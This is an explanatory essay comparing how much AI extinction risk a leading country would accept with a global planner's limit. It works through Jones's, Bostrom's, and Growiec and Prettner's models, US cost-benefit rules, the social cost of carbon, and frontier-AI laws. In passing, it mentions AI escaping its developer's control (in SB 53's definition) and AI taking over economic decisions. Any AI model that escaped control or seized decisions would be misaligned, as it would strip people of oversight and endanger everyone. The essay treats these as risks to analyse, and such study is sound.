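# How much AI catastrophe risk a leading country would accept, compared with the global optimum

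## The question and the basic calculation

Frontier AI is the most capable AI at a given time. A small number of firms build it, most of them in the United States and China. It could raise living standards faster than any earlier technology, but some of the people who build it believe it could also kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control over its own future. Either outcome counts here as a catastrophe, though the basic calculation covers only the simpler one, in which everyone dies.

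A developer nation is a country whose firms or government build the most advanced AI and which can decide whether to go ahead or hold back. It would collect the early profits, wages and tax revenue, while other countries might wait years for theirs. Extinction, however, would kill everyone in every country at once. The developer nation's government could still make its decision by weighing only what its own citizens stand to gain and lose.

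The standard for judging a national decision is the choice of a hypothetical global planner, who counts the welfare of every person in the world. The developer nation may take more risk than the planner would because it ignores the deaths of foreigners. It also ignores their gains, which can be large, so in some cases the planner would accept the higher risk.

The risk a leading country would accept and the global optimum can each be expressed as a risk cutoff, the highest one-time probability of catastrophe at which going ahead with AI still raises expected welfare for the people who count in the decision. *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper by the economist Charles Jones (2023), gives a simple way to calculate this cutoff for a population of identical people. The figures below follow the working paper rather than the version published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as Jones (2024),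 *The AI Dilemma*.

### Putting a value on the risk of death

Welfare in this kind of calculation is the sum of each person's wellbeing in each year, with later years usually counting for less. Expected welfare is the average of that sum over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a society has 100 units of welfare without a new technology and would have 110 with it, but the technology carries a 5% chance of killing everyone, which would leave zero. Expected welfare with the technology is 95% of 110, or 104.5, so the risk is worth taking. At a 10% chance of killing everyone, expected welfare is 99, which is less than the society has without the technology. The risk cutoff, where expected welfare is the same either way, is about 9.1%.

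The hard part is comparing the gain from higher incomes with the loss of life. Economists start from choices people already make about small risks, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay or paying more for a safer car. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $10 million in total to avoid one death on average. That $10 million is called the value of a statistical life. It is based on small reductions in risk, so it is not a price at which anyone would agree to die.

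Jones takes $10 million as a typical American value of life for a 40-year-old with about 40 years left to live, or $250,000 for each of those years. Average consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000 a year. The value-of-life ratio is what a year of life is worth to a person divided by that person's yearly consumption, so it is about 6 for the average American.

The last input to the calculation is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called risk aversion, written gamma. When gamma is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the benefit of one more dollar. When gamma is 2, the benefit falls to a quarter, and when gamma is 3, to an eighth. The number is called risk aversion because people have little reason to risk what they have to get more if extra money quickly loses its value to them.

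With gamma at 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich the person already is, so wellbeing has no upper limit. With gamma above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling, a property called bounded utility. For example, with gamma at 2 and a value-of-life ratio of 6, a year at today's American consumption scores 6 on Jones's scale, where being dead scores zero. Twice the consumption scores 6.5, ten times scores 6.9, and no amount of consumption raises the score above 7.

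### Jones's model, step by step

Jones compares two worlds. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year, roughly the US average over the past 150 years, and doubles about every 35 years. With AI, it grows by 10% a year and doubles about every seven. With some probability, adopting AI kills every human on the day of adoption. Otherwise, fast growth begins and the danger is over. Someone who wants to maximize expected welfare adopts AI if expected welfare is higher with it than without it.

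The model begins with one person's wellbeing in one year, which depends on consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−gamma) / (1−gamma)

When gamma is above 1, the fraction is negative, so without the constant ū a living person would have lower wellbeing than a dead one. Jones chooses ū so that the value-of-life ratio is 6 at today's consumption. If gamma is 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c, and if today's consumption is set to 1, ū must be 7. The constant is also the upper limit on wellbeing.

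Adding up over time requires a discount rate. Jones combines three things in it: people's preference for the present over the future, the birth rate, which works in the opposite direction because new people keep arriving to enjoy later years, and the death rate. He sets the first two together at 1% a year and mortality at another 1%, for an effective rate of 2%. With gamma at 2, total welfare per person alive today is then

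ū / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + growth rate)

The first term is 7 divided by 0.02, or 350, which is what welfare would be if everybody lived at the ceiling from now on. The second term is the shortfall from that ceiling, which is smaller when growth is faster because people get richer sooner. At 2% growth the shortfall is 1/0.04, or 25, and welfare without AI is 325. At 10% growth it is 1/0.12, or about 8.3, and welfare with AI is 341.7.

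Only the risk remains. If AI kills everyone with probability δ, expected welfare from adopting it is (1 − δ) × 341.7, and adoption is worthwhile as long as that exceeds 325. The two are equal at the risk cutoff:

cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI) = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

Doing nothing gives a welfare of 325. With AI, expected welfare is 331.4 at a 3% risk of catastrophe, so it makes sense to go ahead. At a 10% risk it falls to 307.5, which is worse than doing nothing.

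The cutoff is only 4.9%, even though successful AI would make people more than fifty times richer within 40 years. It is this low because the average American already has most of what is at stake. Success adds 16.7 units to the 325 that society has without AI, while catastrophe destroys all 325. That loss is about 19.5 times the gain, so the odds of success have to be at least 19.5 to one. In Jones's setting, an ordinary person already faces a 1% chance of dying each year, so accepting a one-time risk of 4.9% for a fivefold rise in the growth rate is like facing nearly five years of ordinary mortality at once.

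The result depends heavily on gamma. Jones repeats the calculation with gamma just above 1 and with gamma equal to 3, each time resetting ū to keep the value-of-life ratio at 6.

| Risk aversion (gamma) | Ceiling on yearly wellbeing (ū) | Welfare without AI | Welfare with AI | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 349.5 | 538.1 | 35% |
| 2 | 7 | 325 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 316.7 | 322.7 | 1.9% |

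Each row measures welfare in different units, so only the cutoffs can be compared. With gamma near 1, the ceiling on welfare is so far away that growth keeps making people better off, and a society would rationally accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With gamma at 3, it would refuse any risk above one in fifty. Jones leans towards values above 1 because, with gamma at 1 or less, the model would recommend any gamble short of certain death for the sake of infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. He also notes that a large economics literature uses values above 1.

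The other inputs matter less, at least within moderate ranges. With gamma held at 2, growth of 5% instead of 10% lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to 3.2%, and growth of 20% raises it only to 5.9%, because the cutoff is already near its ceiling. An effective discount rate of 1% instead of 2% gives a cutoff of 3.5%, since a society that cares more about the future has more to lose. The value-of-life ratio has a larger effect. A ratio of 12 gives a cutoff of 2.6%, and a ratio of 3 gives 8.7%. Economists' estimates of the value of a statistical life differ by about that much, so the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 4.9%. Jones also runs the model with AI that halves mortality, which raises the cutoffs far above these.

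Jones describes his inputs as illustrations. His paper opens with a simpler model in which society chooses how many years to run a dangerous AI. For the yearly risk he tries 1% and 2%, and says that both are "completely made up", but the result depends heavily on which one he uses. In this model, society should keep running the AI while the yearly risk, multiplied by the value-of-life ratio, is smaller than the growth rate. At 1% the product is 6%, below the 10% growth that AI brings, and with gamma at 1 society should run the AI for 40 years, at a one-in-three risk of extinction. At 2% the product is 12%, so society should shut the AI down immediately.

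The model with the one-time risk avoids this difficulty because it yields the highest tolerable risk and leaves the actual risk to be estimated separately. It still assumes growth of 10% a year, which Jones chose to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), he cautioned that none of his results are predictions or recommendations.

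### Expert estimates of the risk

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it asked them for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian financial press report on them, gives a median answer of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3%. The commentator Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1% and 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has called a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said that nobody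 knows how to estimate the chance.

A 10% risk is about double the cutoff when gamma is 2 and five times the cutoff when gamma is 3, so a society of average Americans should hold back at either value. It should go ahead if gamma is near 1. A researcher at the lower quartile, who puts the risk at 1%, should go ahead in all three cases. The decision depends on both the risk estimate and the cutoff, so reasonable people who agree about the danger can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about gamma.

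The survey also doesn't closely match the model. Its question covers permanent disempowerment as well as death, sets no deadline, and concerns all future AI, whereas Jones's risk comes from a single decision to adopt. The wording seems to matter little, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that four versions of the question drew similar answers in 2023. Who answers may matter more, as only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and it thinks that staff of the leading AI firms are underrepresented because those firms publish less than they used to. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) notes that subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, differ about tenfold on this risk. That gap is wide enough to move the risk estimate across the 4.9% threshold and change the decision.

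Some widely reported risk estimates shouldn't be compared with Jones's cutoffs, because his cutoffs assume that everyone dies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk, but catastrophic harm in that study could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion.

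### What the model leaves out

Jones's decision-maker can adopt AI now or never, with no option to wait while researchers make it safer. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling and only then apply a calculation like his. Waiting can be better even when the present risk is below the cutoff. With gamma at 2 and a present risk of 4%, adopting AI today gives expected welfare of 328, compared with 325 from never adopting it. But if five years of research would cut the risk to 1%, waiting those five years and then adopting gives about 335.5. The cutoff identifies risks at which AI is better than no AI, but a risk below it doesn't mean a government should start immediately.

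The model has no rival countries. If the decision-maker holds back, the danger disappears and growth continues at 2%. A real government may believe that another country will build the same system anyway, in which case holding back gives up the gains without removing much of the risk.

Jones also simplifies by treating a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse, because nobody is left to recover or have descendants. Jones accepts that this instinct could justify lower cutoffs than his.

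The model leaves out differences between people, which is its most important omission for comparing the developer nation with the global planner. Everyone consumes the same amount, and AI starts to enrich everyone at the same time and rate. Jones remarks that poorer people would accept more risk, but his cutoffs are for the average American. Population multiplies welfare both with and without AI, so it cancels out of their ratio, and the cutoff is the same for a nation of 300 million as for a world of 8 billion. A 4.9% chance of killing everyone means roughly 400 million expected deaths, about 16 million of them in a country with 4% of the world's people. A government that counted only those 16 million would accept the same risk as a planner who counted all 400 million, because the gains it counted would be smaller in the same proportion.

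## Whose gains and deaths are counted

Before a government can work out a risk cutoff, it has to decide whose gains and deaths to count. Cost-benefit analysts call this the question of standing. They count gains and losses only for people with standing, which can exclude people the decision may kill.

In Jones's model, whether foreigners are counted makes no difference, because everyone gains and loses alike. It matters when leaving them out shrinks the gains and the losses by different amounts. Governments have long faced this problem with regulations that cost money at home and also protect people abroad. The United States has a written rule for such cases and has changed it twice since 2023.

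### The American rule

A 1993 executive order requires US federal agencies to analyze the costs and benefits of significant regulations before adopting them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, gives instructions for this in Circular A-4. Under the September 2003 version, agencies focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents. They may also estimate effects abroad, such as foreign lives saved, but must report these separately from the main total. That total would therefore include a rule's effects on a French engineer living in Texas but not on her sister in Lyon.

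The wording left some cases unclear, such as that of an American living in Lyon, who has standing as a citizen although any harm to her occurs abroad.

The Biden administration replaced the 2003 circular in November 2023. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell noted that the main focus stayed on US citizens and residents, but that effects on noncitizens abroad could now be relevant in various situations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, agencies were to consider effects on Americans living abroad and on US strategic interests, and in some cases effects on foreigners in their own countries. One reason for counting foreigners was that other countries may be more willing to consider the harm they do to Americans if the United States considers the harm it does to them. That reason still rests on American interests, so even the broader circular fell well short of a global planner's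 view, in which a foreigner's death counts whether or not other countries reciprocate.

The 2023 version lasted about fifteen months. Trump's (2025) *Executive Order 14154*, issued on his first day back in office, made it US policy that agencies evaluating global effects report them separately from domestic ones, and told agencies to follow the 2003 circular when estimating climate damage. On February 12, 2025, OMB withdrew the 2023 version and reinstated the 2003 version. OMB's list of memoranda shows no further change to the circular through June 2026, so the rule about citizens and residents remains in force.

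The circular applies to regulations. A government that lets its companies build more capable AI issues no regulation, so it doesn't need to do an analysis under the circular, however many people the decision puts at risk. A federal rule that slowed the companies down would need an analysis. The agency would count the costs to American firms and consumers and the American lives it expected to save, and would separately report the lives it expected to save elsewhere.

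### The price of a ton of carbon dioxide

Climate policy shows how much an official number can depend on whose losses are counted. The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide, and agencies use it to value rules that reduce emissions. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a ton from an Ohio power plant does most of its damage outside the United States.

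Federal agencies at first used estimates of the worldwide damage from carbon emissions, but the first Trump administration switched to damage within the United States. *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the domestic estimates were about seven times lower. The table gives GAO's figures for both per metric ton in 2018 dollars, at a 3% discount rate.

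| Year of emissions | Worldwide damage | Damage in the United States only |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50 | $7 |
| 2030 | $60 | $8 |
| 2040 | $72 | $9 |
| 2050 | $82 | $11 |

Because the discount rate is the same in both columns, the gap comes only from whose harms are counted, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Lowered Cost of Climate Change, GAO Finds* also reported. Suppose a regulation in 2020 cost American companies $30 for each ton of carbon dioxide it prevented. It would pass a cost-benefit test at the global figure of $50 a ton and fail at the domestic figure of $7. Counting only Americans removes about six-sevenths of the benefit but none of the cost, because the companies are American.

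The administration also raised the discount rate, which gives less weight to damage in later decades. In the proposed repeal of the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era limit on emissions from power stations, the Environmental Protection Agency cut its figure for 2020 from $45 a ton to as little as $1 (Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, 2020). A sevenfold cut would have brought $45 down to a little over $6, and the higher discount rate accounts for the rest of the fall.

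The domestic figure is also less reliable than the global one. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine warned that the models behind it were not designed to estimate damage to a single country, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Didn't Use Best Available Science to Estimate the Costs*. Climate damage abroad can also reach Americans through trade, migration or war, which a model limited to damage on US territory can miss. Seven dollars is still about 14% of the worldwide figure, although the United States has only about 4% of the world's people. One likely reason is that a rich country has more dollars to lose. A planner would have to decide whether a dollar lost in Ohio should count the same as a dollar lost in Bangladesh.

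The estimate rose to $190 a ton under Biden, and the current administration has revoked it (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Jeffrey Clark (2025), then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to consider only the domestic effects of greenhouse gases unless the law requires more. He also told them to stop putting a dollar value on those effects in nearly all cases, which went further than a return to the domestic figure. He argued that the estimates are so uncertain that they would mislead the public when set against more concrete costs. But a total in dollars leaves out any harm that has no dollar value, so in practice harms to Americans go uncounted along with harms to foreigners. The same reasoning would remove AI catastrophe from a cost-benefit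 analysis, since experts' estimates of its probability differ at least tenfold.

### When counting only citizens is enough

Counting only a country's present citizens doesn't always lead to a reckless policy. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley count only Americans of the present generation and use the value of a statistical life that US agencies already apply. These Americans have some chance of dying within the next decade in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster. Shulman and Thornley argue that measures to reduce this chance are cheap compared with the value of the lives they would save, so the government should spend far more on them than it does. Counting foreigners and future people would strengthen the case.

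The argument works because the United States has so many people. Suppose a program lowers the risk of human extinction by one-tenth of a percentage point. Among about 320 million Americans, it would save 320,000 lives on average, worth $3.2 trillion at $10 million each. Worldwide, it would save 8 million lives on average. Counting only Americans therefore leaves out 96% of the deaths, but still justifies a very large program.

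Shulman and Thornley were mainly arguing with longtermists, who believe that the wellbeing of people in the distant future should be a central concern today. Taken literally, some longtermist arguments imply that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people now alive for a tiny reduction in extinction risk, which voters would not accept. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies only much smaller sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley leave a limited role for longtermism, because they think voters would also pay a modest amount for the sake of future generations. This could fund refuges in which a few people could survive a catastrophe and start again, which would save too few of today's citizens to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

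The argument is strongest for safety measures that cost money but leave the benefits of AI in place. It is harder to apply when safety requires slowing AI down, because citizens would then have to wait for higher incomes and medical advances. In Jones's model with gamma at 2, society should accept a 4% risk rather than do without AI, even though everyone's life counts in full. The value of a statistical life is also a poor guide to large changes in the chance of extinction, such as a drop from 20% to 5%, because it is estimated from small risks.

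A country that passes the test may still do less than the global planner would want. After its government has paid for every measure that is worthwhile for its own citizens, other measures may be worthwhile only if foreign lives count. The argument also holds only if the catastrophe would reach the country that is paying. If an AI-designed disease mostly killed people in countries with few hospitals, a government that counted only its own citizens could find little reason to prevent it.

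Politicians may not follow even the domestic calculation. In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered only the interests of people already alive. When a critic complained that this was too narrow a basis for policy, Bostrom replied that real decisions usually have a narrower one. He said voters and governments give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, and relatively little to people alive today in other countries. The critic answered that governments do plan for later generations, for example in their rules for nuclear waste, but agreed that they care less about foreigners.

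Bostrom made this remark in passing and gave no evidence for it. The 2003 circular fits it well, because it counts foreigners only in a separate account. The social cost of carbon fits it less well, because two administrations based it on worldwide damage and two rejected that approach. The weight the US government gives to foreigners has therefore depended a good deal on who was president.

### Whom the AI rules count

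Laws on frontier AI define the harms that AI companies must look out for, rather than requiring the kind of cost-benefit analysis that Circular A-4 describes. Those definitions also determine whose deaths count.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. On a plain reading, deaths anywhere in the world count, because the definition refers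 to "people" without requiring them to be in California or the United States.

New York's legislators took a similar approach in the RAISE Act. The version they passed in June 2025 covered only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, but it defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, regardless of where the victims were. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

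The European Union's AI Act is more closely tied to territory. It defines systemic risk as a risk from the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of their effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level". A disaster that killed people only in Africa would be hard to fit under that wording unless it also affected Europe. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell their models in the EU, so an American company selling there must consider European deaths, even though a US agency following Circular A-4 would report them separately.

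The difference between these laws would disappear in an extinction, but it matters for smaller catastrophes that happen mainly in one region.

Even California's wide definition of harm is far from a global planner's calculation. SB 53 applies the same threshold to 51 deaths as to 8 billion, and it leaves out the gains that people anywhere might get from AI. It also sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. A large developer has to explain the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it chooses those thresholds itself. Foreign deaths therefore count when the company decides what to assess and disclose, but the law lets the company decide how much risk to run.

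## The risk the developer nation would accept

No law limits the risk the developer nation can run, so its government would have to work out its own limit. If it counts only its own people, and assumes they are all average Americans, the limit is the 4.9% that Jones calculated with gamma at 2. That figure assumes that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and changes nothing else. A leading country could gain more than that. Its firms would sell AI to the rest of the world, which could raise incomes at home almost immediately, and its hospitals might have new treatments years before other countries do. Higher incomes raise the limit only slightly, but longer lives raise it several times over.

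### Higher incomes

Suppose that foreign profits double everyone's consumption on the day the country adopts AI, and that consumption then grows by 10% a year. With gamma at 2, welfare with AI rises from 341.7 units to 345.8, and the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 6.0%. If consumption instead jumps tenfold on the first day, the cutoff is 6.9%. Jones also considers the extreme case of a singularity, in which AI delivers infinite consumption at once. Everyone then has the maximum possible wellbeing, welfare is 350 units, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. So foreign profits of any size can't justify going ahead for a government that puts gamma at 2 and the risk at 10%.

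With gamma near 1, by contrast, infinite consumption raises the cutoff from 35% to 93%.

How the gains are divided among citizens can matter more than how large the gains are. In a country where half the people consume 50% of the average and the other half consume 150%, the cutoff with gamma at 2 is 6.6% if AI speeds up growth for everyone. This is higher than in a country of equals because extra consumption is worth more to the poorer half. If only the richer half gets the faster growth, the cutoff falls to 1.7%, because everyone still faces the same chance of being killed but the people who would benefit most from extra income get none of it.

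### Longer lives

An AI that speeds up growth fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones therefore also models an AI that halves mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year. In his model people face the same chance of dying at every age, so this doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

Mortality is part of the discount rate, which falls from 2% to 1.5%. With gamma at 2, welfare with AI becomes

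7 / 0.015 − 1 / (0.015 + 0.10) = 458

compared with 325 without AI. The cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29%. The table shows how the result changes with gamma and with the size of the income gain.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
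| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

At a gamma of 2 or 3, nearly all of the increase comes from lower mortality. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, the cutoff at a gamma of 2 would still be about 26%.

Jones's explanation is that deaths from disease and deaths from extinction are "in the same units". At gamma 2, even infinite wealth would raise the value of a year of life by at most one point, from 6 today to 7. An extra year of life adds 6 or 7 points, and each year lost to extinction subtracts as much. A country that cut ordinary mortality by half a percentage point could run an equal yearly extinction risk without changing any citizen's chance of surviving the year.

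This result assumes a medical breakthrough, which Jones chose to show the size of the effect. It also assumes the benefits begin on the day of adoption, although new treatments need trials and doctors. And it counts citizens who aren't born yet, since Jones's discount rate allows for births. If the birth rate is 1% a year and the government counts only people now alive, the discount rate rises to 3%. The cutoff for growth alone then rises slightly to 5.5%, because extinction destroys less of what the government cares about. The cutoff with halved mortality falls from 29% to about 22%, because the longer lives of future citizens no longer count.

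### Counting only people now alive

The highest cutoffs for acceptable risk come from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only people already alive. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so not building it isn't safe either.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it increases expected lifespan as long as

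(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

The 97% cutoff depends on the 1,400 years. If successful AI added only 20 years to the 40, the cutoff would be 33%. The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life in the 27th century as much as next year. A discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom uses in later models, lowers the cutoff from 97% to about 44%.

Bostrom also considers people who value each additional year of life less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining years or kills them at once. To represent this reluctance, he uses a risk-aversion value of 0.26 for years of life, taken from health economics. A person with that value would refuse the coin toss, but the 97% cutoff falls only to about 93%, because the potential gain is so large, at 35 times the present lifespan.

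As with Jones's cutoff, a risk below 97% doesn't rule out waiting. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people keep dying of ordinary causes. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, launching immediately is best only when the risk is below about 19%. The best delay is about eight months at a starting risk of 20% and a little over nine years at 50%. If research halves the risk every year, waiting is better at any risk above about 3%.

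More elaborate versions assume that safety research goes fastest once engineers have the finished system to study. In these versions, the best strategy is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom cautions that the results don't support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the timing and a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects.

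Besides future generations, he leaves out any extra benefit to the leading country's citizens and any unusual profits and glory for the people who launch the system. Including the extra benefit to citizens would barely change the 97%, which is already close to its limit, but it would matter more for a country that expected modest medical gains.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom's paper on three grounds. First, he objects that it excludes future people, which he finds strange from a philosopher who helped make the far future a central concern in ethics. Second, he argues that Bostrom replaces what people want with what would maximize their years of good life. He says most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, let alone 20% or 95%. Third, he objects that the paper never mentions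 consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

Haggstrom offers no survey to support his guess about how most people would answer, though Bostrom's own coin toss suggests that people's preferences do differ from what would maximize their life expectancy. The same objection applies to Jones, whose value of life comes from choices about small risks. Bostrom and Haggstrom disagree less about the arithmetic on future people than about its purpose. Bostrom presents his calculation as one perspective among several, and Haggstrom replies that this lets Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers may still act on.

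### Age, patience and beliefs

Citizens of one country would disagree about how much risk to accept even if they agreed about the danger. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have less time to wait for a safer system. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, then under his formula a person with 10 years left should prefer an immediate launch at any risk below about 48%, and a person with 60 years left at any risk below about 13%. An aging population should therefore lean towards launching sooner, unless grandparents put their grandchildren's prospects first. Rich countries are older than poor ones, but Bostrom notes that their people still have more years left on average because they live longer, so age alone doesn't give a rich developer nation a reason to hurry.

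Patience can push the cutoff in either direction. If AI only raises incomes, caring more about the future lowers the cutoff, as in the basic calculation. In Jones's singularity case with gamma at 2, lowering the discount rate before mortality from 1% to −0.45% reduces the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%. The rate can be negative because population growth outweighs impatience. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because many future generations would enjoy the longer lives. The cutoff is that high because the calculation adds up welfare over a very long, barely discounted future. Jones checks it with a simpler case, in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%.

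People's own mortality also affects how patient they are. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates a person's chance of dying from humanity's chance of extinction. A purely selfish person discounts the future by both, because either would end their life. Someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves discounts only by the chance of extinction, provided that births replace deaths, because their family continues after they die.

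A simple timing model shows how much this could matter. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI, successful AI would remove that danger, and safety research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year. A government that wanted to give humanity the best odds of survival would wait until the risk from AI had fallen to about 1%. Leaders who cared only about their own survival would also count their personal 1% yearly chance of dying, which AI might remove too, so they would launch once the risk had fallen to about 10%. They would accept about ten times the risk because they give no weight to the generations that would replace them. If a new safety technique cut the risk from 15% to 5%, they would launch immediately, while a government concerned with humanity's survival would still wait.

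These calculations depend on how much danger people believe they face. Growiec and Prettner argue that someone who becomes convinced that extinction is likely will care less about the distant future, and so will be less willing to pay now to prevent it. They make an exception for measures that people trust to work, since these also lower the perceived danger. Their result comes from a model, not from observed behavior, and it has little effect on Jones's cutoff. If fear of other disasters raised his discount rate from 2% to 3%, the cutoff for growth alone would rise from 4.9% to 5.5%. Beliefs about AI itself matter much more, because the government compares its estimate of that risk directly with the cutoff.

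### A planner who accepts almost no risk

The same kind of model can also produce cutoffs far below Jones's. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the main decisions in the economy. Their baseline has growth of 1.75% a year without such AI and 30% with it, a discount rate of 3%, gamma at 1.5, and no medical gains. In that case, a benevolent planner would accept a one-time extinction risk of at most 0.28% in exchange for the faster growth. With gamma at 1 the limit is about 45%, and with gamma at 2 it is about one in 87,000.

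The planner acts for all of humanity, but because everyone in the model is alike, the result would be the same for a single country that counted only its own people.

They also find that, in the baseline, the planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for faster growth only if the extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger kept growing as people got richer, the planner would never accept it.

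The 0.28% is so low in large part because of a hidden assumption about the value of life. Jones values a year of life at 6 times yearly consumption for every gamma. Growiec and Prettner instead set wellbeing to zero at the lowest consumption that keeps a person alive, and their results fit a starting consumption about 47,000 times that level. With gamma at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times yearly consumption. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million per year of life, compared with Jones's figure of $250,000.

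Putting Jones's ratio of 6 into their baseline, with everything else unchanged, raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. The lower figure doesn't follow from ordinary estimates of the value of a statistical life, though readers who think governments badly undervalue life may still prefer it. The value of life also distorts Growiec and Prettner's comparison between gammas, because it rises with gamma in their formula.

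### Citizens and the people who decide

The average citizen may have little influence on the decision. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner make a similar point about political leaders and the heads of AI firms, whose careers they see as a sign of unusually low aversion to existential risk. They argue that if such people decide for everyone, society could choose as if its gamma were 1 or less, even if most citizens have a higher value. In their baseline, that would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 45% or more.

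No study in this research has measured the gamma of AI founders, but the model implies that wealth should make people more cautious, and billionaires the most cautious in the country. With gamma at 2, a person who consumes half the national average has a cutoff of 10%, while someone who consumes ten times the average has a cutoff of only about 0.5%, because more money can add almost nothing to a life already near the ceiling.

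Founders who build AI despite the risk may have a low gamma, but they may also have other reasons. Growiec and Prettner report that several heads of AI firms have put the chance of disaster at roughly 10% to 25% while continuing to build. These founders might expect AI to lengthen their lives, which would justify a risk in that range on Jones's figures. They might want fame or a place in history, or believe that a rival would build the same system if they stopped. Their conduct alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so it can't be used to estimate how much risk they would accept on behalf of a country.

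### Two ways to get the wanted answer

Gamma has so much influence that an official can choose a value to justify the decision the government already wants. In Jones's basic model, a gamma of 1.4 gives a cutoff of 12.4%, so a country facing the 10% risk that the median researcher gave in AI Impacts' survey should go ahead. A gamma of 1.6 lowers the cutoff to 8.6%, so the country should hold back. Growiec and Prettner treat any value from 0.7 to 2 as plausible, and no evidence is precise enough to distinguish 1.4 from 1.6.

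They also note that estimates of gamma come from ordinary choices about money, such as how evenly people spread their spending over time, so it isn't clear that the same number describes how people feel about extinction. The best safeguard is to choose gamma before looking at the risk estimate, publish the cutoffs for several values of gamma, and keep the value-of-life ratio the same for all of them. If the decision changes within the plausible range of gamma, the government should say so rather than report a single figure.

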